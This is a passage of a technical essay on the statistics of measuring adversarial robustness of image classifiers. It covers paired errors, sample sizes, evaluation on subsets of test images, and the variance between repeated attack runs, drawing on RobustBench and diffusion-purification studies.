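Models also tend to agree on ordinary images. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers on ordinary photographs. Over all 2,145 pairs, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. That is a discordant share of 15% instead of 38%, and a kappa of about 0.6. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) measures how often the weaker of two classifiers is right where the stronger is wrong, using the same 66 classifiers. The more accurate a classifier was, the less often this happened. Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional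 networks of different designs agreed with one another more than human observers did about which altered pictures were hard.

Why networks should also fail on the same images under attack is less well understood. *Shared Vulnerabilities* offers a partial explanation.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares the input regions to which different classifiers remain sensitive under attack. The similarity was near zero between ordinary classifiers and between an ordinary and a robust one. It was consistently positive among adversarially trained classifiers, even across architectures, and perturbations made for one of them fooled the others more often. This is indirect evidence about discordance, which depends on a separate attack against each network and not on whether one perturbation fools both.

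With kappa between 0.71 and 0.77, the 2021 leaders would disagree on 10.3% to 13.0% of images, a range that includes the critical 12.4%. They are probably more alike than the networks in the ten upgrades, since both are WideResNet-70-16s trained with extra data. The lead is therefore more likely significant than not, but only a count of the images on which they disagree would establish this, and none seems to have been published. Anyone with enough computing power could make such a count for most pairs on the leaderboard, because the RobustBench library offers most of the ranked networks for download. For the two pairs near 71%, the same range of kappa implies disagreement on about 9% to 12% of images, three times the highest rate at which their gaps would be significant. Those gaps are well within sampling error unless the networks are unusually similar.

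### How many images a given gap needs

Someone planning an evaluation has to choose enough images to detect a gap of a given size. The probability that a test detects a real difference is called its power, and 80% is the usual minimum.

The observed gap varies around the true gap δ with a standard error of √(d/n). It has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, because a normal variable stays above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean with probability 80%. So

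δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d/n), and therefore n ≈ 7.85 d/δ².

| True gap | d = 5% | d = 10% | d = 15% | Separate images, per model (scores near 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 2,940 | 8,240 |
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,850 | 11,800 | 33,000 |
| 0.5 points | 15,700 | 31,400 | 47,100 | 132,000 |
| 0.2 points | 98,100 | 196,000 | 294,000 | 824,000 |

The last column replaces d with 2p(1 − p), the sum of the two models' separate variances. At a discordant share of 10%, testing both models on the same images reduces the number needed to detect a half-point gap from about 132,000 per model to 31,400, which is still about three times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

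With 10,000 images, the smallest gap that a test detects with 80% power is 0.63 points if the discordant share d is 5%, 0.89 points if it is 10%, and 1.09 points if it is 15%. With the 5,000 images of the ImageNet leaderboard, these gaps are 0.89, 1.25 and 1.53 points. For two unrelated networks with about 75% robust accuracy, near the current top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the kappa values above imply a discordant share of 9% to 11%, so the smallest detectable gap is 0.8 to 0.9 points.

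These figures are larger than the smallest observed gap that is significant. At d = 10% on 10,000 images, an observed gap of 0.62 points is just significant, but a true gap of that size would produce a significant result only half the time. A true gap of 0.5 points would do so 35% of the time, and one of 0.2 points 10% of the time.

Low power also distorts significant results. In the 0.2-point case, every significant gap is at least 0.62 points, more than three times the true gap, and about one in twenty favours the worse network. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn of both effects, which statisticians call magnitude and sign errors, in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. If papers report mainly their significant gains, the literature will overstate progress.

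Card and colleagues examined how common low power was in language-processing research. For each test in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, they estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that McNemar's test would detect with 80% power. On MRPC, which has 1,725 items, that improvement was 1.62 points, but papers claiming a new record on it reported an average gain of 0.63 points. On the smallest test, which has 147 items, it was 5.26 points, and the average reported gain was 1.72. Most papers had not tested significance, so Card and colleagues predicted the power of each past comparison from the others. Only 46% of the comparisons would have had adequate power, and about 51% would have been significant.

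One version of MNLI, a GLUE test, has 9,796 items, almost as many as the CIFAR-10 test set. The smallest detectable gain on it was 0.67 points, which corresponds to one model being right and the other wrong on about 5.6% of items. Robust networks need more images to detect the same gap because their scores are further from 100%, which leaves more room for disagreement. If their mistakes were independent, two models that both score 91.6% would disagree on 15% of items, and two that score 70% would disagree on 42%.

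Planning requires an estimate of d, which is unknown before the evaluation. Card and colleagues suggest measuring it on validation data, which developers set aside from both training and the final test. For pairs of models on the reading test SQuAD 2.0, agreement on the validation data predicted agreement on the test data with a correlation of 0.99. A developer of a robust network could attack the old and new versions on a few thousand held-out training images and put the resulting d into the formula. If that isn't possible, the measured 11% to 14% is a reasonable starting point for networks that score around 60%.

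### Paired and clustered errors since Miller

Miller applied these methods to language model evaluation and recommends reporting the difference between two models with its paired standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation between the models' results. Miller's sample-size formula has the same form as the one above, with added terms for models that may answer the same question differently each time. Miller's worked example gives 969 questions for detecting a 3-point difference, but it mistakenly uses 1/9 as the variance of the difference. With the assumed correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1/12, and about 727 questions are enough.

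Miller's formula for grouped items also has a paired version. It first adds up the deviations Dᵢ − δ within each group, and then squares the totals:

SE = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (sum of Dᵢ − δ within the group)²).

For images, the groups would be sets of near-duplicates. If every CIFAR-10 test image had one near-duplicate with the same outcomes, the variance of the gap would double, and the lead would be significant only if the 2021 leaders disagreed on at most 6.2% of images, down from 12.4%. If only 5% of the images belonged to such pairs, the limit would be 11.8%.

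*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured paired errors for more than 100,000 pairs of language models. On most tests, the variance of the difference between two models was close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's result. As a rule of thumb, then, the standard error of a difference is about the same as that of one score.

The rule does not hold for robust image classifiers. At a score of 59%, it predicts a discordant share of 24%, about twice what Angioni and colleagues' results show. The difference probably comes from the randomness of language models, which can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In Wang's data, this randomness usually contributed more to the paired error than the choice of questions did. Two equally good language models therefore disagree often, even when the same questions are hard for both. RobustBench's networks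 and AutoAttack have little or none of this randomness, so most of the extra disagreement is absent. Applying the rule to robust accuracy would overstate the standard error by more than a third.

For the same reason, averaging over repeated runs helps much more with language models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a difference between two typical models must reach 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging, 8 points with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 points with both.

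Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests the procedure on two independent samples of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero, before comparing that model with a modified version. The equivalent check for a classifier is to attack one network twice with different random seeds, so that any discordant images come from the attack. When a comparison finds no change, Kaplan also states how large a change could have gone unnoticed.

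Paired errors are harder to report on a leaderboard than in a paper that compares two models. Wang points out that no single error bar per model can be right for every comparison, because the error depends on the pair. For example, two versions of one network may disagree on 2% of images while each disagrees with a third network on 12%. Chandrahas tested the ranks of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, but only their overall scores were public, so the analysis had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant, though some of them might have been in a paired test.

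Wang asks leaderboard maintainers to release results for individual items, as do Card and colleagues. For robust accuracy, one bit per image would record whether a network classified it correctly under attack, so the whole CIFAR-10 test set would take 1,250 bytes per network. Anyone could then count the discordant images for any two networks.

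## What is lost by testing on the first thousand images or another subset

Attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images can take days or months, so many researchers attack only a few hundred or a thousand. Using fewer images makes every score less certain. How much it harms a comparison between networks depends mainly on whether they were all tested on the same images.

### What an attack costs

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, timed several attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. PGD with 100 restarts took 31,900 seconds, almost nine hours, to measure one network's robust accuracy at five perturbation budgets, or about 6.4 seconds per image and budget. On the full test set, it would have taken about 89 hours per network. FAB, now the third stage of AutoAttack, took 3.4 hours with 100 restarts and covered all five budgets in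 a single run. The comparison involved several networks and three ways of measuring distance, so Croce and Hein attacked only the first 1,000 test images, or the first 500 for the ℓ2 norm (straight-line distance).

Purification defences, which try to remove the attacker's changes before the picture reaches the classifier, take far more compute to attack. The best known is DiffPure, which *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* introduced in 2022. It adds enough random noise to the picture to mask the attacker's changes, then removes the noise in many small steps with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures. An attacker has to compute the gradient through all these steps and, because the noise is different every time, average it over several draws.

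Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, use 200 attack steps with 20 draws per step, or 4,000 gradients per image. With 30 passes through the diffusion model for each gradient, one experiment takes almost ten days on an A100 GPU. If an experiment means one run over their 512 images, each image takes about 28 minutes, and the full test set would take more than six months.

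The number 512 comes from the DiffPure paper, and later work on purification has largely kept it. Lee and Kim use 512 random CIFAR-10 images, as do Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) in *ADBM*. *MANI-Pure* (2025) follows earlier papers in using 512 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet, and also limits its main attacks to 10 steps to save computation. Cost has also limited test sets for other kinds of defence. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) therefore ran attacks of 5,000 and 10,000 steps on 2,200 random ImageNet images, and said that in their experience larger sets change the numbers very little.

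When computing time is short, it is usually better to test fewer images than to weaken the attack, for example by cutting it to 10 steps. DiffPure's original evaluation gave a robust accuracy of 71.29% for one version of the defence. Li and colleagues measured only 45.83% with 200 attack steps, 20 draws per step and gradients through the whole defence. The original figure was at least 25 points too high, while the standard error from using 512 images is only 2.2 points. An overestimate that large would have been detectable even with 100 images, where the standard error is 5 points.

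### Twenty-five networks on 512 images

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* shows in an appendix how testing on a subset changes scores. To compare DiffPure fairly with adversarially trained networks (those trained on attacked images), its developers ran AutoAttack on 25 such networks, using their own 512 images, and printed the results beside RobustBench's. Eleven of the networks defend CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. The table lists them by their RobustBench score and names each after the first author of the paper that introduced it. "Small" means WideResNet-28-10 and "large" means WideResNet-70-16.

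| Network | All 10,000 images | 512 images | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi 2021, large, extra data | 66.58% | 68.56% | +1.98 |
| Gowal 2021, large | 66.11% | 66.60% | +0.49 |
| Gowal 2020, large, extra data | 65.88% | 66.02% | +0.14 |
| Rebuffi 2021, large | 64.25% | 64.46% | +0.21 |
| Gowal 2021, small | 63.44% | 65.24% | +1.80 |
| Gowal 2020, small, extra data | 62.80% | 62.70% | −0.10 |
| Rebuffi 2021, small | 60.75% | 61.72% | +0.97 |
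| Wu 2020, small, extra data | 60.04% | 62.11% | +2.07 |
| Zhang 2020, small, extra data | 59.64% | 59.96% | +0.32 |
| Gowal 2020, large | 57.20% | 59.57% | +2.37 |
| Wu 2020, small | 56.17% | 59.18% | +3.01 |

Ten of the eleven networks score higher on the subset, by up to 3.0 points, and the average shift is +1.2 points. The 512 images happened to be slightly easier than the full set. This is ordinary chance variation, because the standard error of a single score on 512 of the 10,000 images is about 2.1 points.

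If the networks' errors were independent, the shifts would also have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, but the actual figure is 1.07. Much of the error is therefore common to the networks and cancels when they are compared on this subset.

The spread of the shifts also gives a rough estimate of how often these networks disagree. For two networks tested on the same subset, the squared difference between their shifts should average about d/512, where d is the discordant share. Solving for d gives about 12%. Angioni and colleagues measured 10.8% to 14.3% with a weaker attack, so using the full AutoAttack does not seem to change the discordant share much.

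Because the error is shared, anyone who tests a new adversarially trained network on these 512 images could correct its score by subtracting the average shift of 1.2 points. Based on the eleven networks, this would reduce the standard error from 2.1 points to about 1.1. The correction could help less with a purification defence, because different images may be difficult for it.

The shift also depends on the attack. For ten CIFAR-10 networks under the ℓ2 norm, the shifts range from −0.9 to +1.7 points and average almost zero. Four ImageNet networks all score higher on 512 images than on RobustBench's set, by 0.7 to 2.9 points.

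The appendix concludes that the subset is adequate because most scores move by less than 1.5 points and the relative performance of the methods stays the same. The first statement is true of 16 of the 25 networks. The second is false, since four pairs change places:

| Pair | RobustBench's images | 512 images |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi 2021, small / Wu 2020, small, extra data | 60.75% / 60.04% | 61.72% / 62.11% |
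| Rebuffi 2021, large / Gowal 2021, small | 64.25% / 63.44% | 64.46% / 65.24% |
| Rony 2019 / Ding 2020 (ℓ2) | 66.44% / 66.09% | 66.41% / 67.77% |
| Gowal 2020, large, extra data / Rebuffi 2021, large (ℓ2) | 80.53% / 80.42% | 79.88% / 80.86% |

The appendix lists Rony's and Ding's networks under the same architecture and without extra data, so they can be compared directly. Rony's network leads by 35 images on the full test set, but Ding's leads by 7 on the 512-image subset, or 1.4 points. The other three pairs differ in size or training data, so one could argue that nobody would compare them directly.

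All four pairs were less than one point apart on the full set. The three groups of networks contain 11 pairs that close, so four of the 11 changed order, while none of the other 95 pairs did. The subset therefore preserves the order of networks that are far apart but is unreliable for those within a point of each other. It can also distort the size of a large difference: the small Gowal network with extra data leads the small Wu network without extra data by 6.63 points on the full set, but by only 3.52 on the subset.

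### The same subset, a new subset, or the full set

The error in comparing two networks depends on how their evaluation sets are related. The table gives the standard error of the difference between their robust accuracies, in percentage points, when both score about 70% and they disagree on 12% of images. These standard errors apply to claims about images in general.

| Images attacked | Subset of 512 | Subset of 1,000 |
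|---|---|---|
| The same subset for both networks | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| A subset for one, all 10,000 for the other | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| A separate random subset for each | 2.9 | 2.0 |

If both networks were tested on all 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be 0.35 points. With only 512 images, a difference has to reach 3.0 points to be significant at the 5% level if both networks are tested on the same subset, and 5.6 points if they are tested on separate subsets.

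Separate subsets can be a problem when researchers repeat one another's work. Lee and Kim measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 51.13%, and Li and colleagues later measured 45.83% with a newer attack. If the two groups drew their 512 images separately, the standard error of the difference is up to 3.1 points, so a drop of 5.3 points isn't quite significant. The newer attack may well be stronger, but running both attacks on the same images would give much better evidence.

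Comparing a subset score with a full-set score has a smaller random error than comparing scores from two separate subsets. But if the subset is easy, every defence tested on it gains the same unfair advantage over every score copied from the leaderboard, and testing more defences on that subset doesn't average the advantage away.

Comparing DiffPure's ℓ2 scores on 512 images with Rebuffi's full-set scores would have reversed two rankings. On the 512 images, the small version of DiffPure scores 78.58%, ahead of Rebuffi's small network at 78.32% but below that network's full-set score of 78.80%. The large version of DiffPure scores 80.60%, behind Rebuffi's large network at 80.86% on the same images but above that network's full-set score of 80.42%. DiffPure's developers avoided both errors by running the older networks on their own subset.

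They made an exception for one of their headline results. For DeiT-S, a transformer image classifier, they report a gain of 7.68 points on ImageNet, from 35.50% to 43.18%. The 35.50% comes from an earlier paper, not from their 512 images. The four ImageNet networks with both kinds of score did 0.7 to 2.9 points better on the subset, so a fair comparison would probably have shown a gain of 5 to 7 points.

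Lee and Kim put purification scores from 512 images in the same table as scores of adversarially trained networks. At least some of the network scores come from a different set. The table lists 66.56% and 65.87% for two networks, exactly their scores on the 2021 leaderboard. On 512 images, each image changes the score by 0.195 percentage points, so a single attack run can give 66.41% or 66.60% but not 66.56%.

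Lee and Kim's main finding on CIFAR-10 still holds, because their best purification method trails adversarial training by about ten points under PGD. Their ImageNet result is less certain. They report 42.15% for their own method and 39.11% for a network by Salman and colleagues, a lead of 3.04 points. No single run on 512 images can give 39.11% either. In the DiffPure appendix, a ResNet-50 by Salman and colleagues scored 2.93 points higher on 512 images than on RobustBench's set. A similar shift here would remove nearly all of the lead.

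Later papers copy such scores. For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, list the values from DiffPure's 512 images, which reverse the order of Rony's and Ding's networks, but their values for two ImageNet networks match RobustBench's larger set. Their own method leads the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by about 17 points under AutoAttack, far too much for the choice of images to explain. The greater risk is that the attack was too weak, because they computed gradients through only part of their defence.

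*PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 67.9% for its own method and 42.2% for DiffPure, but the DiffPure figure comes from another paper and was measured with a different version of the attack. Here too, the difference in attacks matters more than the sampling error.

Smaller gains are harder to detect on a subset. *NADD* (2026) reports improvements of 3.16 and 1.79 points over the previous best purification method on CIFAR-10. On the usual 512 images, these would be 16 and 9 images. If both methods were tested on the same images and disagreed on 12% of them, the larger gain would be barely significant and the smaller one would not be significant. Randomised defences probably disagree more often. *DBLP* (2025) counts accuracy with and without an attack together, and reports average gains of 1.14, 0.64 and 0.04 points under three attacks. A gain of 0.04 points is one image in 2,500.

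Comparing results from different image sets can make a longer attack look weaker. Zoran and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 36.18% for one ResNet-152 on the full ImageNet test set with 1,000 attack steps, and 36.69% on their 2,200 images with 5,000 steps. The extra steps are unlikely to have caused the rise, and the change of images is enough to explain it, because the standard error on 2,200 images is about one point. Their remark that larger sets change little can therefore be true of whole points but not of tenths of a point.

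### Whether the first thousand images are typical

All these standard errors assume a random subset. The first 1,000 images of a test set are a random subset only if somebody shuffled the set beforehand.

MNIST is an exception. According to its documentation, the first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000 because the two halves come from different collections of handwriting. A score on the first 1,000 digits will therefore tend to be too high, and the usual interval does not account for this. The effect on Croce and Hein's study is probably small, because it compared attacks on the same digits.

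Taking the first 1,000 images can be a worse mistake on ImageNet, whose validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. Common software loads the images class by class, so the first 1,000 cover only 20 classes, all of them fish or birds. A random draw, such as RobustBench's, avoids this problem.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images are as hard to defend as the rest. Such a test would need only per-image results from networks that researchers have already attacked on the full test set, but it could detect only a large difference. For a network with 70% robust accuracy, the gap between its scores on the first 1,000 images and the other 9,000 has a standard error of 1.5 points even if the images are in random order. Adding more networks helps little, because they mostly fail on the same images.

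Using the same 1,000 images in every paper makes results comparable, but the papers then all share the same sampling error, even if the test set is in random order. Developers who keep testing on these images may also end up choosing methods that happen to do well on them. Drawing a new random subset for each study avoids both problems, provided that the researchers run every network they compare on it and publish the list of images.

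### A quick attack on every image and a slow one on a sample

Evaluators can estimate the score that a slow attack would give on the full test set with less compute by running a quick attack on all the images, then running the slow attack on a random sample and measuring only how many more images it breaks. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator.

Let W be the share of all N images that survive the quick attack. In a random sample of n images, let D be the share that survive the quick attack and then fall to the slow one. The estimate of robust accuracy under both attacks together is

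R = W − D,

and its standard error as an estimate of the full-set score is about

SE = √(D(1 − D)/n).

Suppose the quick attack leaves 59% of the 10,000 test images correctly classified, and the slow attack breaks a further 3% of a 1,000-image sample from the test set. The estimated robust accuracy is 56%, with a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or 0.54 points. Using only the 1,000 images would give a standard error of 1.57 points. The first error is smaller because the sample is used only to estimate a correction of about 3 points to the quick attack's result, which was measured on every image.

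These figures ignore the finite-population correction, which reduces them to 0.51 and 1.49 points. A claim about images in general is also subject to the sampling error of the full test set, which raises the estimator's standard error to 0.71 points, compared with 1.57 for the sample alone. Matching the estimator's precision with the slow attack alone would take about 4,850 images.

The slow attack has to run only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the quick attack, here about 590 of the 1,000. AutoAttack's stages work the same way.

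Croce and Hein's running times show how much time this could save. Running FAB with 10 restarts on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images would take about 3.4 hours, and running it with 100 restarts on 1,000 images would take another 3.4 hours. Running 100 restarts on every image would take 33.6 hours. In their 30 ℓ∞ tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the extra restarts lowered average robust accuracy by 0.7 points. A correction of that size, measured on 1,000 images, has a standard error of about 0.27 points.

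If the slow attack breaks no additional images in a random sample of 1,000, the rule of three replaces the formula. We can then be 95% confident that the slow attack would lower the full score by at most about 0.3 points.

The method works well only if the quick attack is nearly as strong as the slow one. AutoAttack's first stage left the Carmon network at 61.74% and all four stages brought it to 59.53%, a drop of 2.21 points. Measuring that drop on 1,000 images would give a standard error of 0.46 points instead of 1.55. On the Zhang–Xu network the drop was 35 points, from 71.40% to 36.45%, and the standard error would be 1.51 points instead of 1.52, so the first stage would have barely helped. Researchers can tell from the sample which case applies, because a large D means a large standard error.

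The gain is also smaller when comparing two networks, because testing both on the same subset already removes much of the error. If the slow attack lowers each score by 3 points and the networks disagree on 12% of images, the standard error of the difference between their scores falls from 1.1 points to about 0.8.

No suitable quick attack exists yet for purification defences. BPDA, the quick attack that many papers used, replaces the gradient of the purification step with a simple approximation. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure scored 81.45% under BPDA and 46.84% under their own attack, so the correction would be almost as uncertain as the score itself. A version of their attack that followed half as many denoising steps gave 50.12%, which is close enough to the full attack's score to be useful. But if running time grows in proportion to the number of passes through the diffusion model, even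 this version would take one A100 about two months on all 10,000 images. Researchers who test such defences will have to keep using a few hundred images, and a score near 50% on 512 images has a 95% interval of about ±4.3 points.

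## How much the result changes when the same attack is run again

Two runs of the same attack on the same network and images can give different scores, because attacks start from random points and some also search randomly. With AutoAttack and a deterministic network, the scores usually differ by only a few images in 10,000. Such a small spread does not show that the score is accurate.

### The variance between runs

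The per-image success probability qᵢ is the chance that a single attempt by a given attack breaks image i. For AutoAttack, one attempt here means one pass through all four stages. An image that the network misclassifies before any attack has qᵢ = 1, and an image with no adversarial example within the budget has qᵢ = 0. (The formula for pooled runs used qᵢ for the chance of surviving, but the product qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) is the same either way.)

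Let Bᵢ = 1 if a run breaks image i, and Bᵢ = 0 if it does not. The variance of Bᵢ is qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). The attack draws separate random numbers for each image, so the variances add up. The score is m = 1 − (1/n) × ΣBᵢ, and therefore

variance of m = (1/n²) × Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ).

Only images that the attack sometimes breaks and sometimes misses contribute to this sum. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images have an even chance of breaking and the others always have the same outcome. The sum is 100 × 0.25 = 25, so the standard deviation is 5 broken images, or 0.05 percentage points in the score. Even if all 10,000 images had an even chance of breaking, the standard deviation of the score would be only 0.5 percentage points.

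Strong attacks leave few images undecided because they try each one many times. If ten independent attempts each had an even chance of breaking an image, all ten would fail in only one of 1,024 runs on average, and the image would add about 0.001 to the sum instead of 0.25.

Weaker attacks vary more. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) tests an attack that uses only the network's output scores. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy under attack was up to 1.2 points for a single classifier and up to 0.3 points for the average over eleven classifiers. The 1.2 is the largest of 44 standard deviations, each calculated from three runs, so the typical spread is probably smaller.

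### RobustBench's four-seed test

Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four networks from their leaderboards.

| Network | Test | Images | Robust accuracy, mean ± standard deviation | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal 2020, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 10,000 | 62.82% ± 0.016 | 0.48 |
| Rebuffi 2021, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 10,000 | 78.80% ± 0.000 | 0.41 |
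| Wu 2020, WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 10,000 | 28.84% ± 0.018 | 0.45 |
| Salman 2020, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5,000 | 25.31% ± 0.010 | 0.61 |

For the Gowal network, the standard deviation between runs is 1.6 images, and the sampling error is thirty times larger. All four runs on the Rebuffi network gave the same score, and the runs on the ImageNet network differed by one image.

Four runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. For the Gowal network, the true value could plausibly be between 0.009 and 0.06 points, but even 0.06 is an eighth of the sampling error.

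Repeating the attack therefore barely makes the score more precise. The attack's randomness accounts for only about 0.1% of the binomial variance here, so averaging over any number of runs could reduce the standard error only from 0.4833 to 0.4830 points. Each run on this network took 11.8 hours on one V100 GPU.

### Why a small spread is weak evidence

All four runs attacked the same images, so their agreement doesn't show how the network would do on other images. It is also little evidence of whether the attack missed adversarial examples. If an image has adversarial examples that the attack can never find, its q is 0 and every run counts it as robust. Robust accuracy is then overestimated by the same amount in every run, which doesn't increase the spread.

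Images that the attack breaks only rarely have almost the same effect. Suppose that all the undecided images have the same q, and that together they produce the Gowal network's spread of 1.6 images. The sum of q(1 − q) must then be 1.6², or 2.56. Several very different situations fit:

| Chance of breaking each undecided image | Number of such images | Average overestimate they cause |
|---|---|---|
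| 50% | 10 | 0.05 points |
| 10% | 28 | 0.26 points |
| 1% | 259 | 2.6 points |
| 0.1% | 2,563 | 25.6 points |

The last row is very unlikely for this kind of network, since adding the MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack lowered the 2021 leaders' scores by only one to six images. But that evidence comes from a different attack. The four seeds alone cannot rule out any row, and finding the closest one takes many more restarts on the surviving images.

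### A difference of one image in a thousand

In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) tested what each part of AutoAttack contributes by switching parts on and off. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images on four networks. Three are robust: a WideResNet-28-10, a smaller PreActResNet-18 and a transformer, XCiT-L12. The fourth, a sparse ResNet-18, relies on obstructing the attacker's gradients.

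They ran the first stage alone, the first two, the first three and all four, each with and without random starting points and with and without averaging repeated gradients. With two norms, this made 32 configurations for each robust network. The sparse network had 16, because they tested it only under ℓ∞. All runs used one fixed seed. These are the numbers of broken images without gradient averaging:

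| Network and norm | First stage, fixed / random start | All four stages, fixed / random start |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, ℓ∞ | 286 / 286 | 322 / 322 |
| PreActResNet, ℓ∞ | 388 / 388 | 414 / 414 |
| XCiT, ℓ∞ | 403 / 400 | 419 / 420 |
| Sparse ResNet, ℓ∞ | 643 / 656 | 865 / 863 |
| WideResNet, ℓ2 | 161 / 161 | 172 / 172 |
| PreActResNet, ℓ2 | 324 / 324 | 342 / 342 |
| XCiT, ℓ2 | 273 / 272 | 285 / 285 |

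Including the runs with gradient averaging, there are twelve comparisons of the full attack on the robust networks. With random starting points, the attack broke the same number of images in nine comparisons, one more in two, and one fewer in one. Melis and colleagues call changes of about 0.1 points negligible and note that their direction is inconsistent.

A new seed alone might change the result by one image. If undecided images are as common as in the Gowal network, the standard deviation between runs on 1,000 images is about 0.05 points, or half an image. Fixing the seed makes a result reproducible, but it is still a single draw. Running ten seeds for each setting would estimate the average effect on these 1,000 images with a standard error of about 0.2 images.

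Turning gradient averaging on or off gives another rough estimate of the noise. Averaging should have almost no effect on a network that returns the same gradient every time, yet it changed the full attack's count on the robust networks by up to two images in either direction. The comparison is imperfect because turning averaging off also set the initial gradient to zero.

The effect of random starting points could be larger on images in general than on the 1,000 tested. Even if they had changed the outcome for none of those 1,000, the rule of three would allow them to change it for up to 0.3% of all images. That is 30 images on the full test set, nearly as many as separate some models ranked next to each other on the leaderboard.

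The sparse network behaves differently, as expected from the variance formula. Its obstructed gradients leave the attack's outcome undecided for many images, and random starting points broke 13 more images in the first stage. With all four stages, random starting points broke two fewer images without gradient averaging and five more with it.

Melis and colleagues recommend using only the first two stages on ordinary robust networks, because the other two take about three quarters of the running time and broke at most two more images. This is sensible for quick tests during development but riskier for a leaderboard, because two images in 1,000 correspond to 20 in 10,000, more than half of the 34-image lead near 71%.

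### Software, hardware and retraining

Changing the software version can change a result more than changing the attack's seed. When Croce and colleagues added ImageNet to RobustBench, a model's clean accuracy varied by up to 0.16 points, or eight of the 5,000 images, between versions of PyTorch and torchvision, the libraries that run the networks and prepare the images. The four attack seeds moved the ImageNet score by only one image. Croce and colleagues suspect that the libraries' versions resize images slightly differently, and they fixed the versions for all later evaluations. They did not see this problem on the other datasets.

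Rerunning the attack on one computer won't reveal the error caused by different library versions, because every run uses the same ones. Croce and colleagues expect this error not to affect the overall ranking, which is reasonable for networks several percentage points apart. But two networks separated by fewer than eight images could swap ranks if their developers used different versions.

The same software can give slightly different outputs each time it runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum, and graphics processors often add numbers in no fixed order. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can change the predicted class of an unaltered input that lies very close to a decision boundary. They estimate that ignoring the effect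 can overstate robustness by up to 4.6%, but they tested a linear classifier and networks for graph data, not image classifiers. Croce and colleagues report no effect on accuracy in RobustBench's tests with ordinary image corruptions, such as blur.

A ± after a robust accuracy can also describe the variation from retraining the network. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports AutoAttack results over three seeds, with spreads of 0.37 to 0.68 points at a budget of 2/255. These must be training seeds, because clean accuracy also varies, and rerunning an attack on a deterministic network would not change its clean accuracy. Retraining can change certified (proven) robustness far more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten training seeds.

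### Defences that are themselves random

A randomised defence may classify the same attacked picture correctly once and wrongly the next time, so repeated tests of it vary much more than tests of a deterministic one. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, DiffPure's robust accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images is 70.64% ± 0.39. When its developers also randomised the amount of noise the defence adds, the spread rose to 1.45 points, and to 2.74 with a wider range of noise levels. On ImageNet, the spread was between 0.95 and 1.96 points.

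The standard deviation of 2.74 points is above the maximum of 2.2 that the variance formula allows for 512 independent images. Perhaps a small number of repeats happened to differ widely, or the defence used the same random noise level for many images at once, so their outcomes were correlated.

DiffPure's reported spread of ±0.39 points also did not show that the attack was weak. Using a stronger attack, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured a robust accuracy of 55.96%, a drop of 14.7 points, or 38 times the reported spread.

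The measured accuracy of a randomised defence also depends on when an image counts as broken. Suppose a network misclassifies an image 5% of the time. If an attack checks the image 20 times and counts it as broken after any failure, the chance of counting it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This makes the defence look weaker than it is in normal use, where it classifies each image once. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports an accuracy of 83.83% for a defence when any failure counts as a break, but 88.62% ± 0.46 when the network classifies each final attacked image once.

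The same rule can also make a defence look too strong. AutoAttack stops working on an image once the network has misclassified it, even if that happened by chance. If the evaluator then classifies the saved image again, the network will often get it right. Liu and colleagues changed AutoAttack to test each candidate image 20 times and keep the one that fooled the network most often. DiffPure's measured robust accuracy fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, and that of two related defences fell by 10.9 and 9.6 points.

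Evaluators have several ways to avoid these errors:

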